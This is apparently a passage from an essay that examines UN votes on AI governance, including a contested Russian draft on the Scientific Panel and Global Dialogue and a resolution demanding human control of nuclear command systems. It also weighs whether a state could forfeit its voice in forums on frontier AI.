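The reports also disagree about abstentions. The Russian mission counted 42, but EconoTimes, relaying the UN, gives 47. The UN's figure is more likely to be right because it brings the total to 183 votes, the same number that states cast that day on a text about sandstorms and one fewer than on a text about trade. With 42 abstentions, the total would be only 178. The trade text also had 47 abstentions, so somebody may have copied a figure into the wrong line, but the UN's count is still the better one to use.

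Abstentions don't count towards the result, so Russia needed only more votes for than against. Of the 183 governments that took part, 79 (43%) voted yes and 104 voted no or abstained. These figures don't support Chumakov's claim that most delegations didn't believe the opponents' arguments.

Zambia was among the states that abstained. It said that nobody had secured the money for developing and least developed countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. A resolution about a government's right to attend is of little use if that government can't afford to send a statistician. Zambia was asking for the funding that would give it a say in the discussions, while the draft's supporters and opponents had spent their time on other matters.

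The draft then went to the full Assembly, which was due to consider it in December. The Assembly seldom reverses its committees, because the same 193 states vote in both.

### When states did vote for restraint

The Russian draft gave governments no chance to vote on a catastrophic risk, but they had one in December 2025. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) describes a new resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, in which the Assembly demanded that humans keep control of them. A machine acting on a false alarm before anyone can check it is among the easiest AI dangers to picture.

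| Date | What states voted on | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Human control of nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| December 2025 | Further exchanges on military AI | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Scientific Panel's 40 members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026 | The Russian draft on the Panel and the Dialogue (in committee) | 79 | 57 | 47 |

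With very few possible exceptions, the 118 governments that demanded human control can't launch a nuclear missile, but one could kill their people. Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Exposed states voted in large numbers as the argument for hearing them predicts. The vote required little of them, since none had to give up a weapon and the demand isn't binding. Still, it was a clear request for safety from governments that are assumed to care only about access.

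The United States and Russia were on the same side in both December votes and on opposite sides in November 2026. They seem to agree when a resolution might restrain their own forces and disagree about who should lead the discussion of everything else, so the division over the Russian draft doesn't reflect two fixed camps. Russia's draft left out military uses, in keeping with the Panel's and the Dialogue's mandates. Russia probably didn't mind this omission because, as 72News notes, it sees no need for further limits on military AI.

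American policy also changed quickly. The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one a year later, warning of a regime of "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In February 2026 only Paraguay joined it in voting against the members of the Scientific Panel, according to the UN account of that meeting. In November, 56 other governments joined it in voting against the Russian draft. They did so because the text was Russian and contested, not because the United States had persuaded them to give up on the Panel. Most of the objections the UN reported were about protecting the existing arrangements.

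The speeches and votes moderately support the assumption that exposed states would use a voice to reduce catastrophic risk. They did so when someone asked them a plain question about a specific danger. When they chose their own subject, most of the governments quoted in September talked about access, national control or who writes the rules. Nobody has yet asked the Assembly to vote on whether developers should have to test frontier models for the ability to cause mass death, so how Nigeria would vote on that is unknown.

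### Could a state lose its right to speak?

If Nigeria's representative said at every hearing on frontier AI that the danger was imaginary, an official in Washington might conclude that Nigeria had wasted its chance and needn't be invited again.

Whether that would be fair depends on why Nigeria was invited. If it was invited because Nigerians are in danger, a foolish speech changes nothing, because they are in just as much danger afterwards. A patient has a right to hear about the risks of an operation even if he spends the whole appointment asking about something else. But if Nigeria was invited because wider participation leads to better decisions, then what states say matters. A long series of useless hearings would weaken that case for every state, though one unexpected fact about a hospital's power supply might make up for many dull speeches.

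Shettima's speech isn't clearly a misuse. He may think that better medicine and harvests are worth a small chance of disaster, and some of his citizens would agree. People who have lost a child because they had no doctor could see a cautious European's priorities as a luxury. But when he uses the word "paranoia", he dismisses the danger without weighing it. A good chair would ask him how large a risk he would accept on the nurse's behalf, and whether anyone had consulted her.

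A state would be misusing its voice if, for example, it agreed to stay silent in exchange for a data centre, presented invented evidence or talked until time ran out. Each of these can be remedied without excluding the state. Governments could be required to declare what developers have paid them, other delegates can challenge evidence, and the chair can cut off a speaker. Pakistan's long block on the fissile-material talks suggests that more drastic steps are easier to justify against a state that misuses a veto.

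A government that neglects its people's safety is more like a lawyer who sleeps through a trial. The defendant still has a right to a defence, so the court finds another lawyer. The nurse can't replace her government so easily, but a forum could also hear a nurses' federation or a member of the Nigerian opposition on her behalf.

Somebody would also have to decide which governments had misused their voice. If denying the danger were enough, the United States would be among the first excluded, and a forum on frontier AI would be fairly pointless without it. If the frontier states decided, they could silence any government that annoyed them, which it might do just by asking for cheaper chips.
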